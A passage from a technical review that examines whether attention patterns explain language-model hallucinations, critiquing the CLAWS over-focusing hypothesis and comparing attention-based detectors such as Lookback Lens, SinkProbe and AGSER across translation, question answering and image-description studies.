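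The same reasoning applies to the worked solutions, but removing their share lowered the score. The paper doesn't specify whether Kim and colleagues rescaled the remaining four shares to sum to one. If they didn't, removing any one of the five shares would take away no information, and the drop must come from how the network trained or from the choice of seed. If they did, the guideline share would really be missing, and the tiny drop from removing it would mean that it adds little to the information in the ratios among the other shares.

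The results on the other contests are another reason not to read much into any single row. On A(J)HSME, removing the worked solutions raises the score, and removing the response lowers it the most. Each score is again the best of 20 seeds, and without the spread across seeds, we can't tell how much of this is noise. Training a detector on the guideline share alone would be more informative, and deleting the guidelines from the prompt and counting the errors would be better still.

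Changing the layer had even less effect than removing a share. For Qwen, three-class AUROC stayed between 57.8 and 59.3 across the six depths tested, from layer 5 to the last, and it was similarly stable for DeepSeek. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it would also be expected if the detector relied partly on section lengths, because the token counts in the denominators are the same in every layer.

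### Other explanations for the guideline gap

Kim and colleagues did not test any alternative to over-focusing, and there appears to be no published replication. The explanations below are inferences from the study's design.

The attention sink is one candidate, because extra weight on the prompt's first token can raise the guideline share even if the model doesn't use the guidelines more. Some models' chat templates put a start marker or a system message before the user's text. The paper doesn't mention these tokens, so the sink may be inside the guideline section or just before it. If it is just before, the guideline section could still receive some of the extra weight, since Xiao and colleagues found that the first few tokens acted as sinks together.

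Problem difficulty could also confound the comparison. The proportion of DeepSeek's solutions labelled hallucinated rises from 36% on A(J)HSME to 67% on AIME. CreativeMath covers an even wider range of difficulty, with 50 problems from each of eight contests. Three of these (the USAJMO, the USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad) ask for proofs, and small models will rarely solve their problems. Kim and colleagues chose the 29 reference problems to reflect the spread of difficulty, so the hallucinated class probably contains far more solutions to hard problems than the typical class does. Any feature more common in the prompts of hard problems would then correlate with hallucination, even if it didn't cause it.

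The length of the worked solutions could be such a feature. Hard problems tend to need long solutions, and a longer section gets less attention per token if its total attention stays the same. The guidelines have the same wording in every prompt, so their length stays fixed and their share goes up. In the previous section's example, lengthening the worked solutions from 300 to 900 tokens raises the guideline share from 31.5% to 32.9%.

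The detection scores fit this explanation fairly well. With the trained network, AUROC is 5 to 20 points lower on each of the three HARP contests than on the CreativeMath test set, for all five models. A detector that had partly learned to recognise hard problems would do well on a mixture of school contests and olympiads but lose much of its advantage within one contest. The drop doesn't prove the explanation, because detectors usually do worse on data from a new source. Comparing solutions to the same prompt would show whether the explanation is right, but the published charts pool all the prompts.

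The 1,023-token limit also ties output length directly to the label. A response cut off at the limit before it states an answer can't match the worked solutions, so the judges should mark it as incorrect. That response also has the maximum length, which by itself raises the guideline share. Harder problems probably make long responses more common. *HARP* reports that frontier models spend more computation on harder problems without being told to, and the smaller models in this study may do the same. Kim and colleagues report neither the average length in each class nor the number of solutions that hit the limit.

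The worked solutions may explain the result through real differences in attention. A model can most easily write a typical solution by following one of the examples, which requires attending to them. When it attempts something new, it relies on them less and is more likely to make a mistake. If so, the relevant difference is how much the model copies, and the guideline section's share of attention rises mainly because the worked solutions' share falls. The number of examples is a further complication because it varies between prompts and could affect both accuracy and the length of the section containing them.

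A related possibility is that the request for novelty causes both the attention and the errors. The guidelines define what counts as new, so a model might attend to them more when it tries an unusual method, and unusual methods fail more often. If so, creative solutions should have guideline shares about as high as hallucinated ones, because they are the unusual attempts that worked. In the charts, creative solutions fall between the hallucinated and typical classes, which only partly fits this explanation. But a solution needed only one judge's vote to count as creative, so the creative class may include many ordinary solutions that pull its average towards the typical class.

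These explanations make different predictions about the other sections, which the table compares with the reported pattern for Qwen. Each row shows how the attention shares in hallucinated solutions would differ from those in typical ones if only that factor changed, with any attention it moved coming from or going to all other tokens in proportion.

| | Guidelines | Problem | Worked solutions | Instruction | Response |
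|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for Qwen | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| More weight on the first token | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Longer response | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Longer worked solutions | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Less copying from worked solutions | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |

All four factors raise the guideline share, so the finding that holds across the five models can't distinguish between them. No single factor or mixture of them reproduces the full Qwen pattern, because each changes the shares of the problem and the instruction by the same proportion, whereas in Qwen the two moved in opposite directions. Something else must have differed between the classes. Attention could have shifted from the instruction to the problem, as the over-focusing hypothesis might predict. The incorrect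 solutions could also have had shorter problem statements, which would raise the problem's attention per token. Shorter problem statements, combined with more weight on the first token, would be enough to produce every entry in the top row.

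## Attention in correct and hallucinated outputs in other tasks

If over-focusing on one part of the prompt commonly caused hallucination, a pattern like the one in *CLAWS* should appear in other tasks. Researchers have compared attention in correct and hallucinated translations, answers to factual questions and descriptions of images. Their results differ in direction, sometimes for the same model.

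### Machine translation

In 2018, machine translation researchers suggested a version of the hypothesis, that a model hallucinates when it relies on the same few tokens of the source sentence at every step. Their evidence came from attention plots of recurrent networks, an older architecture. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on an English-to-Chinese Transformer in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*.

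Hallucinated translations are rare, so Xu and colleagues provoked them by altering the English in 50,000 sentence pairs from the model's training data. They deleted letters, capitalised words or inserted a random token at the start. In one example, they deleted a few letters from a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad, and the model produced Chinese text about administrators' right to delete comments. They counted a translation as hallucinated if it shared almost no wording with the model's translation of the unaltered sentence and that earlier translation was reasonably good. This gave 623 pairs of good and hallucinated translations from misspelling, 270 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion. Because both translations in a pair come from nearly the same sentence, the difficulty of the text can't explain much of the difference between them.

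Xu and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure what the model relied on. This method starts from the model's score for the token it produced and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one raised the result. The total stays constant, so the method ends with contributions that sum to one across all the source tokens and the tokens of the translation so far. Attention weights can't show the relative contributions of the source and the translation so far in this kind of translation model, because it reads the source through a separate softmax whose weights sum to one however little the source affects the output.

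The source sentence contributed about 0.1 more to hallucinated translations than to good ones. This contradicts another theory from translation research, that a model hallucinates when it makes too little use of the source and continues its own text instead. Earlier researchers had also suspected that hallucinations came from the token marking the end of the source, which carries little information and can draw attention much as a sink does. This token accounted for 10.8% of the source's contribution in hallucinated translations and 11.2% in good ones, so it doesn't explain the errors either.

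Hallucinated translations differed in how contributions were distributed within the source. Fewer source tokens made a large contribution, and the same tokens dominated from one output token to the next. The table gives the difference between hallucinated and good translations in standard deviations. It separates repetitive hallucinations from fluent ones and compares contribution scores with plain attention weights.

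| Measure | Hallucinated translations | Proportion of source tokens with high scores | How little the distribution changes between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution scores | Repetitive | −1.05 | +3.16 |
| Contribution scores | Fluent | −1.13 | +2.16 |
| Attention weights | Repetitive | −1.03 | +1.92 |
| Attention weights | Fluent | +0.51 | −1.10 |

Contribution scores and attention weights agree for repetitive hallucinations but have opposite signs for fluent ones, which are closer to the errors of today's language models. In fluent hallucinations, the contribution scores were concentrated on a few tokens and stayed there, while the attention weights covered more tokens than usual and moved around more. A researcher with only the attention weights would have rejected the over-focusing hypothesis for translations whose contribution scores support it.

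Even the positive result concerns a few tokens inside one section. It doesn't show that a model attends more to one section of its input than to another, which the over-focusing hypothesis requires.

### Factual questions and bug reports

The broadest comparison in text-only language models is by Jalilifard and colleagues, who mapped individual heads and found higher self-attention in hallucinated answers from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions, and 3,610 from NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches. Each model answered every question at a low and a high sampling temperature. GPT-4 labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and in a check of 100 prompts its labels were correct for 87% to 92%, depending on the model.

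In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention entropy was higher when the model hallucinated, meaning that heads spread their weight more evenly over tokens. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, average entropy hardly differed between correct and hallucinated answers.

Attention can be diffuse and still over-focus on one section of a prompt, because entropy measures how attention is spread across tokens, regardless of which section they belong to. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens of guidelines and a 10-token problem, and a head gives each section half its attention, spread evenly over that section's tokens. The entropy is 4.49 (using natural logarithms). If the guidelines' share rises to 80%, still spread evenly, the entropy rises to 5.20 because more of the attention is now on the longer section. But if all the extra attention goes to a single guideline token, such as an attention sink, the entropy falls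 to 4.12. The guidelines gain the same amount of attention in both cases, so a change in entropy doesn't show whether any section gained attention.

Higher self-attention fits the hypothesis less well, because when a response token attends more to itself, it must attend less to the prompt and the earlier response combined.

Jalilifard and colleagues did find one pattern in all four models. In the last layer, most heads had lower Forman–Ricci curvature when the answer was hallucinated. Curvature describes a link between two tokens in the network of attention weights, and a low value is supposed to indicate a bottleneck, where information passes through few routes. In Llama, however, hallucinated answers had lower curvature and more evenly spread attention, which is odd because the researchers argue that spreading attention evenly should reduce bottlenecks.

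Answer length could explain both differences. The curvature formula subtracts a term for every neighbouring token, and the entropy formula does not correct for the number of tokens, so longer texts tend to have lower curvature and higher entropy. If Llama's hallucinated answers were longer than its correct ones, both differences could appear without any change in how it used the question. The correct and hallucinated answers also respond to different questions, so question difficulty may contribute too.

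*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, Patil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring attention by section, but it answers a different question. In the study, Llama 3.2 summarised 80 software bug reports under three headings: steps to reproduce the bug, actual behaviour and expected behaviour. Three of the researchers judged the results and found missing information in 47.9% of the summary segments and fabricated content in 12.3%. Most of what the study calls hallucination is therefore omission, which wouldn't count under the definition used so far.

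For the attention analysis, Nirujan and colleagues switched to other models and a larger set of 10,304 reports. They ran each report through five encoders (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, SciBERT and DeBERTa), which read text but don't write summaries. They then averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers and computed, for each section S with nₛ tokens:

Attn(S) = (1 / nₛ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, summed over all tokens i and j in S

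The first formula measures attention among the tokens within a section. The second measures attention from one section to another, such as from the steps to the expected behaviour. Neither formula uses an output, so their values can't differ between correct and hallucinated summaries.

Expected behaviour had the highest score in all five encoders, and the steps to reproduce had the lowest. Nirujan and colleagues concluded that models under-use the steps and so make more errors there. They describe a "strong correlation" between attention and susceptibility to hallucination but give no coefficient, and a correlation across only three sections would mean little.

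Section length may explain the ranking, because the formula favours short sections and the paper describes the expected-behaviour sections as typically concise. Its later experiments can't show whether length is the explanation, because the researchers inserted artificial errors into the reports and deliberately put the most (1,600 of 3,800) into the steps. The study neither supports nor contradicts the over-focusing hypothesis, although the paper's interpretation, that too little attention to a section causes errors, points the other way.

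### Descriptions of images

Research on vision-language models usually starts from the same idea, that a model describes objects that aren't in the image because it attends too little to the image. A model that attends less to the image must attend more to some of the text, which could be the system prompt, the question or the model's own answer. Few studies measure all three.

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two models, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, describe 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects in each image. They counted an object word as hallucinated if the labels didn't include that object. In both models, attention to the image was lower in every layer for hallucinated object words than for correct ones. In MiniGPT-4, every attention head showed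 the same difference, with p-values below 0.001.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found no such gap. They also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO photographs and checked each object word against the labels. They focused on layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is highest when the model names an object. The attention mass on the image in those layers was about the same for real and hallucinated objects, and far higher for both than for words that don't name objects.

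The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* extends the result to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Shikra-7B. For all three models, it reports no statistically significant difference between correct and hallucinated outputs in the layers where image attention peaks, and very similar attention curves across all layers. The Shikra result directly contradicts Yang and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement may be about size, since even a negligible difference can be statistically significant. Yang and colleagues also measured how widely each head spread its attention over the image, and again found significant differences between real and hallucinated words, but these appeared only beyond the fifth decimal place. The gap in attention mass is evidently larger, since it is visible in their charts, but the p-values don't show how large. Yang and colleagues also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank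 test, which is for paired measurements, even though they described their two groups of words as independent.

The prompts also differed. Yang and colleagues asked for a description "in detail", whereas Wang and colleagues wrote only "Describe this image." Leng and colleagues observed that attention to the image declines as the answer gets longer. If invented objects tend to come late in a description, the model will attend less to the image when naming them than when naming real ones, just because of their position. Asking for detail could widen this gap by making descriptions longer. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position would test whether position explains the gap.

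Wang and colleagues argue that what the model attends to matters more than how much it attends. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to find the closest word. The most-attended image patches decoded to the right word for real objects, but usually not for hallucinated ones. When LLaVA hallucinated a mobile phone, for example, it was attending to a blurry patch of ground.

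Wang and colleagues then masked the most-attended patches and had the model describe the image again. About two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread those patches. The rest remained, and the model's attention moved to a different part of the image. In one of these cases, the model added a microwave to a kitchen that had none while attending to a patch that decoded to "vent". They compare this to a routine in which the model attends to some part of the image before naming an object, even though the context has already determined the word. On that account, the attention in those cases doesn't cause the error.

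Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, looked at attention before an object is named. They collected descriptions of 5,000 COCO images and studied two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. For each object noun, they measured attention at every position from the start of the description up to the noun, and compared the stretches leading to real objects with those leading to invented ones.

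Before inventing an object, the model attended less to the image in its early layers but more in its middle and deep ones. It also attended less, per token, to the text prompt and its own earlier text, and its attention was more diffuse overall. All of these differences except those in image attention grew as the model got closer to the noun. The lower attention to the model's own text is surprising, because Hu and colleagues start from the common view that models invent objects by relying too much on language.

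The way Hu and colleagues selected examples may explain some of this. If a description contained an invented object, they kept only the real objects that came before the first invented one, because the model might already have gone wrong after that point. In describing their data, they don't mention matching real and invented objects by position.

Position matters because their measure divides attention to the generated text by the number of tokens generated so far. Suppose a real object comes after 20 tokens of text with a total attention mass of 0.20, and an invented one comes after 60 tokens with a total of 0.30. Attention per token falls from 0.010 to 0.005, even though total attention to the generated text rises by 50%. The prompt's length is fixed, so this division can't explain why the prompt loses attention, but attention to the prompt can also fall as the answer gets longer. Position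 affects the entropy result less because Hu and colleagues adjust entropy for the number of tokens.

Hu and colleagues tested which differences are informative by training a small network to recognise the stretches that led to invented objects, then removing one kind of measurement at a time. Removing the image-attention measurements lowered AUROC from 91.3 to 78.9 for Qwen and from 90.5 to 81.7 for InternVL. Removing the prompt-attention measurement lowered it by less than three points for each model. But the comparison is uneven, because image attention supplies 1,152 numbers per token, one for each head in each layer, while prompt attention supplies a single average over all heads and layers.

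*When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines how an error develops from layer to layer. The researchers showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture and asked, "Is the cricket bat under the batter's body?" The correct answer was no, but the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.58. Its attention to the image stayed high while the wrong answer was forming, and peaked in the layer where the model was most confident in that answer. Cao and colleagues call this a confident hallucination, though 0.58 is not far above an even chance.

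Cao and colleagues also analysed questions from the MME benchmark that the model got wrong, and read off the answer that individual layers would have given. The layer with the most attention to the image gave the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases, while the layer in which attention varied most smoothly between neighbouring patches did so in 43%. They take this to mean that the correct answer briefly resurfaces in that second layer. However, MME questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

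All of these cases were errors, so they can't show whether correct answers involve more or less attention to the image. But they show that a model can attend heavily to the image and still be wrong, which means low attention to the image can't explain every visual hallucination.

### Which parts of the input gain or lose attention

The closest parallel to the *CLAWS* finding is Yu and colleagues' result, mentioned earlier, that hallucinated outputs from LLaVA-1.5 had more attention mass on the system prompt. Like the *CLAWS* guidelines, the system prompt comes at the start of the input, so an attention sink could produce both results. Hu and colleagues found less attention to the prompt before the model mentioned invented objects, but their prompt was a request to describe an image and had no long guidelines to over-focus on.

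In several tasks and models, the comparisons support the weakest of the three claims, that attention differs between correct and hallucinated outputs. They don't show a general tendency to over-attend to instructions, because the differences involve different parts of the input and some change direction with the model, layer or measure. The table gives the direction of each difference for hallucinated outputs relative to correct ones.

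| Study | Models | Part of the input | Direction in hallucinated outputs | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Five mathematics models | Guidelines | More | Unknown, because the charts are rescaled |
| Xu and colleagues | English–Chinese translation model | Whole source sentence | More, by contribution score | About 0.1 of the total |
| Xu and colleagues | Same | A few source tokens | More concentrated by contribution score; by attention weight, only in repetitive outputs | 0.5 to 1.1 standard deviations |
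| Jalilifard and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | All tokens | More diffuse, with less self-attention in most heads | Varies by head |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | Phi-4, Qwen3-32B | The current token itself | More in most heads | Varies by head |
| Nirujan and colleagues | Five encoders | Sections of a bug report | No comparison of classes | None |
| Yu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | System prompt | More | AUROC 0.823 at the last position |
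| Yang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4, Shikra | Image | Less in every layer | Shown in charts; p < 0.001 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Shikra, Qwen2-VL | Image | No clear difference | Not significant |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B | Image | Less in early layers, more in middle and deep ones | Shown in charts |
| Hu and colleagues | Same | Text prompt and earlier output | Less per token | Shown in charts; grows towards the noun |
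| Cao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Image | High during one error, with no comparison of classes | None |

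## What attention-based detectors predict

Detectors test the second claim, that attention predicts hallucination in new cases. Most attention-based detectors do clearly better than guessing. But nearly all of them use hundreds or thousands of attention measurements at once, so a high score shows only that attention carries some information about errors, not that one section of the prompt gets too much attention. Whether a detector supports that narrower conclusion depends on what it measures and which measurements it relies on.

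### Attention to the prompt and to the response

Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) set the pattern for later detectors. Its premise is that a model misreports a document when it attends too little to the document and too much to the text it has already generated. At each generation step, the detector computes a lookback ratio for every attention head, C / (C + R), where C is the head's average attention per context token and R is its average attention per token generated so far.

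A ratio of 0.5 means the head gives the average context token as much weight as the average generated token. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each step yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and pass the averages to a logistic regression, which multiplies each one by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

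Lookback Lens was trained on Llama-2-7B's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions with supplied documents. In the easier test, GPT-4o had already marked where each hallucination began and ended. In the harder one, the detector classified windows of eight tokens, as it would have to while a model is writing. The table gives AUROC for Lookback Lens and for a similar classifier that uses the model's internal vectors from layer 28 instead of attention.

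| Trained on → tested on | Lookback ratios, marked spans | Internal vectors, marked spans | Lookback ratios, windows | Internal vectors, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

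Attention-based detectors predict hallucination well when they are trained and tested on the same task. When tested on a different task, they still work on marked spans, but on windows of text they lose more than half of their advantage over guessing. Detectors that use the model's internal vectors lose even more.

Chuang and colleagues also applied the detector to Llama-2-13B. Because this model has more attention heads, they fitted a linear map from its ratios to the smaller model's. The transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.806 on marked spans in answers to questions, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the 13B model.

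The lookback ratio in Lookback Lens measures how much attention a head gives to the prompt as a whole, while the over-focusing hypothesis concerns how attention is distributed within the prompt. If a head shifts attention from the problem to the guidelines, its lookback ratio stays the same.

Both could be true of the same output if the model attends less to the prompt as a whole but more to one section of it. In the earlier invented example, the prompt's 580 tokens have a total attention mass of 0.62 and the response's 400 tokens have 0.38, which gives a lookback ratio of 0.53. If the response's mass rises to 0.45 in an incorrect solution and the guidelines' mass rises from 0.40 to 0.42, the combined mass of the other three sections falls from 0.22 to 0.13. The lookback ratio then falls to 0.46. If those three sections' masses shrink in proportion, the guidelines' attention share rises from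 31.5% to 40%.

Even in Lookback Lens, less attention to the context doesn't always count as evidence of hallucination. Some heads have positive coefficients, so more attention to the context relative to the generated text counts towards a factual answer, but other heads have negative coefficients. Chuang and colleagues trained separate detectors on the 100 most positive and the 100 most negative heads. Trained on questions and tested on summaries, the detectors scored 0.754 and 0.744, so the two groups were almost equally informative. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep the response consistent with itself, which requires attending to the generated text. The signs are hard to interpret because each coefficient describes what a head adds to the information from the other heads, but they leave open the possibility that some heads attend too much to the context when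 the model hallucinates.

### Attention sinks as a signal

SinkProbe, the detector of Binkowski and colleagues, drops the division between prompt and response. It measures how strongly attention piles up on a few tokens, wherever they are. For each head, it first gives every token a sink score, the average weight that the token receives from its own position and all later ones:

sᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σᵤ aᵤᵢ

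Here aᵤᵢ is the weight that position u gives to token i, the sum runs from position i to the end of the text, and nᵢ is the number of positions in that sum. The table shows this calculation for one head and an invented text of four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from position 1 | 1.0 | | | |
| Weights from position 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Weights from position 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
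| Weights from position 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sink score | 0.775 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

The detector then sorts the scores and keeps the k highest. With k = 2, it would keep 0.775 and 0.200 for this head, without recording which tokens they came from. It does the same for every head and joins the results into one list. For Llama 3.2 3B, the ten highest scores from each of 672 heads make a list of 6,720 numbers. Finally, a logistic regression learns from labelled answers how to combine these numbers.

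Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four models and seven datasets of factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 labelled most answers by comparing them with reference answers, and a program checked the answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC of seven attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The table compares it with Lookback Lens, which the researchers retrained on the same data.

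| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B, Lookback Lens | Llama 3.2 3B, SinkProbe | Mistral-Nemo, Lookback Lens | Mistral-Nemo, SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| UMWP (mathematics) | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.866 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.835 | 0.866 | 0.878 |
| NQ-Open | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.741 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.821 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.783 | 0.790 |
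| HaluEvalQA | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 |

SinkProbe's lead is consistent but small. In most rows it is smaller than the variation between the five parts of the data. Binkowski and colleagues also report results for the best of nine values of k, a setting that Lookback Lens doesn't have.

The Lookback Lens ratio was designed to detect when a model fails to read its source document, but it predicts errors on TriviaQA about as well as on any other dataset. TriviaQA questions come without a document, so the ratio must be detecting something else there.

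The location of the sinks is relevant to the over-focusing hypothesis. In Llama 3.2 3B, the token with the highest sink score was almost always in the prompt, typically the marker that opens the text. The second-highest was usually in the prompt too. Lower-ranked sinks were often in the generated answer, especially on GSM8K. In both the prompt and the answer, the top sinks were mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and simple formatting rather than content words.

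The top sink alone gave a strong signal, and performance improved markedly as k rose from 2 to 5. So attention to an almost meaningless token at the start of the prompt can help predict errors, which makes it more plausible that a sink explains the guideline gap in *CLAWS*. A low sink score can also predict hallucination, because a coefficient can be negative, so the signal isn't necessarily extra attention.

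Binkowski and colleagues also argue that several earlier detectors rely on sinks without naming them:

- LLM-Check averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. If later tokens put most of their weight on a sink, they have less left for themselves, and the average falls.
- A detector based on graph Laplacians treats the attention weights as links in a network and computes a set of numbers called eigenvalues. Because tokens can't attend to later tokens, each eigenvalue is simply a token's sink score minus its attention to itself.
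- TOHA treats a strong attention weight as a short distance and finds the shortest set of links that connects the response tokens to the prompt. Sinks create short distances, so the links often run through them.
- Lookback Lens has no exact formula connecting it to sinks, but the weights must sum to one. A sink in the response takes weight from the prompt and lowers the lookback ratio, while a sink in the prompt does the reverse.

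This can make the lookback ratio misleading. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the opening marker has a high ratio, which would normally suggest that it relies heavily on the context, but it may be using almost none of it.

The researchers call sink scores a "correlational signal" and not proof that sinks cause hallucinations.

### Detectors that separate parts of the input

AggTruth, a detector by Matys and colleagues, uses only attention to the supplied passage. The simplest version uses each head's total attention to it. For most of the models and datasets, supported text went with more attention to the passage, in some cases for almost every head, so the warning sign is usually too little attention to the passage.

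The AggTruth paper also retested Lookback Lens on Llama-2 and found that, when trained on summaries, it was barely better than chance on questions. Chuang and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.660 for this transfer, measured on windows of text. In the retest, their released classifiers scored 0.506 on both question datasets, and retrained versions scored 0.523 and 0.521. AggTruth scored 0.724 and 0.660 on the same datasets. It leaves out the system prompt and the question because they change from task to task, and the result fits that reasoning.

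AggTruth's advantage is less certain in the other direction, from questions to summaries. It scored 0.670 and 0.710 on the two summary datasets, against 0.643 and 0.681 for Lookback Lens. But the researchers chose the head-selection method behind these AggTruth scores based on its results on the test data. With all heads, AggTruth scored 0.582 and 0.697, which is below Lookback Lens on the first dataset and above it on the second.

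Mi and colleagues divide the input more finely. Their detector for factual answers uses each head's attention shares for the four segments described earlier: the task instruction, question, response trigger and response. They train it with a method called LaaB, in which the language model also judges whether its answer is true and a second detector learns to predict whether that judgment is right. If the model judges its answer true, the answer and the judgment are either both right or both wrong. If it judges the answer false, exactly one of them is right. Training pushes the two detectors towards predictions that fit this rule. Only the first detector is needed after training.

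The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for factual and hallucinated answers, on Llama 3.1 8B. In the last two columns, the detector was trained on the other three datasets and tested on the one in the row.

| Dataset | Attention shares | With LaaB | Attention shares, unseen dataset | With LaaB, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.7 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| MMLU | 72.7 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 63.6 |
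| NQ-Open | 68.6 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| HaluEval | 75.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 69.9 |

Attention shares for named segments predict errors, and the detector works just as well on TriviaQA without training on that dataset. Its performance drops most when it is not trained on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions look quite different from those in the other datasets. For three of the four models, a detector based on internal vectors scored higher on average than the attention-based one. Because the classifier uses all four shares together, its scores don't show whether too much attention to the instruction, or to any other segment, predicts errors.

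*The Map of Misbelief* separates two kinds of error. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the supplied text or add to it, and extrinsic ones come from gaps in what the model learned in training. Its detector extends an earlier one called RAUQ, which gives each generated token a confidence:

cₜ = α pₜ + (1 − α) aₜ cₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. In RAUQ, aₜ is the attention from each token to the one before it, so low confidence carries over from token to token. In the new version, aₜ is the average attention per input token, on the theory that a model that pays little attention to the input is relying on its training instead. The detector averages −log cₜ over the answer in each layer and uses the highest layer average as its uncertainty score.

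The attention-based detector worked best for intrinsic hallucinations. One test used passages that contradict themselves, so no question about them has a valid answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.469 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Semantic entropy did best for extrinsic hallucinations. According to the paper, this is because a model's answers vary when it lacks a fact, whereas contradictory passages produce consistent wrong answers.

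However, attention may have contributed very little to the 0.722. Attention weights averaged over m input tokens can't exceed 1/m, so with a 500-token input the attention term adds at most 0.002 to a token's confidence. The rest is roughly αpₜ, a rescaled token probability. Perplexity uses the same probabilities and scored only 0.504, so something else must explain the gap.

Answer length is a plausible explanation for the result. If the calculation starts from the first token's own probability, the formula multiplies every later probability by α but not the first, so longer answers get higher uncertainty scores. With α = 0.2 and a probability of 0.9 for every token, a one-token answer scores 0.11 and a ten-token answer scores 1.55. Testing answer length alone as a detector would show how much of the result it explains.

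*Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an experiment, because its detector, AGSER, changes the input. AGSER ranks the tokens of a question by how much attention they receive from the question's last token, averaged over layers. It separates the two thirds of tokens that receive the most attention from the remaining third, has the model answer each part, and measures how many words each new answer shares with the original answer. A correct answer should stay similar when the model sees only the high-attention tokens and change when it sees only the rest. AGSER therefore subtracts the second overlap from the first, and a low result indicates hallucination.

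On questions about books, Llama-2-7B mostly behaved this way. When it was given the high-attention tokens, its new answer had an overlap of at least 0.75 with the original in 59% of cases where the original was correct, but only 3% where it was hallucinated. When it was given the low-attention tokens, its answer never came close to a correct original, but had an overlap of 0.25 or more with about 15% of the hallucinated ones. Those hallucinated answers evidently depended little on the words that received the most attention. AGSER's AUROC was 0.859 for books, 0.935 for films and 0.974 for facts about countries. It needs no labelled training data.

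This result is weak evidence against over-focusing. If a few over-attended words had caused the wrong answer, a query made of the most-attended words should usually reproduce it, and it usually didn't. But wrong answers may be unstable, and almost any cut might change them. Removing a random third of the tokens would show how much of the change is due to attention. AGSER also measures agreement with the original answer, not correctness, so the new answer may be just as wrong. Finally, the questions have no long guidelines that could distract the model, so the test provides little evidence about over-focusing on a section.

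### Which heads carry the signal

If over-focusing were a specific mechanism, we might expect the same few heads to show it in many tasks. In 2026, Van Dijk looked for such heads in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B by measuring how far each head's attention was from uniform, then fitting logistic regressions that discard most of these measurements. No selected head was shared by all three model families, and none was selected for all four datasets.

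The comparison between model families is weaker evidence than it sounds. Van Dijk counted two heads as the same if they had the same layer and head number, but training doesn't give matching numbers to heads with matching functions, so head 5 in layer 12 of Llama may do something different from head 5 in layer 12 of Mistral. A fair comparison would match heads by what they do, as Chuang and colleagues tried to do with their linear map.

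The comparison between datasets avoids this problem because the heads belong to the same model. But when several heads carry similar information, this kind of regression tends to keep one and drop the others, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Van Dijk found signs of such overlap. Removing the 50 most influential heads from the detector for Llama on TriviaQA raised its AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. Binkowski and colleagues found that a similar regression needed only 1% to 4% of the sink scores. These results suggest that many heads carry much the same information about errors, so a detector can use a small set of heads even if other sets would work as well.

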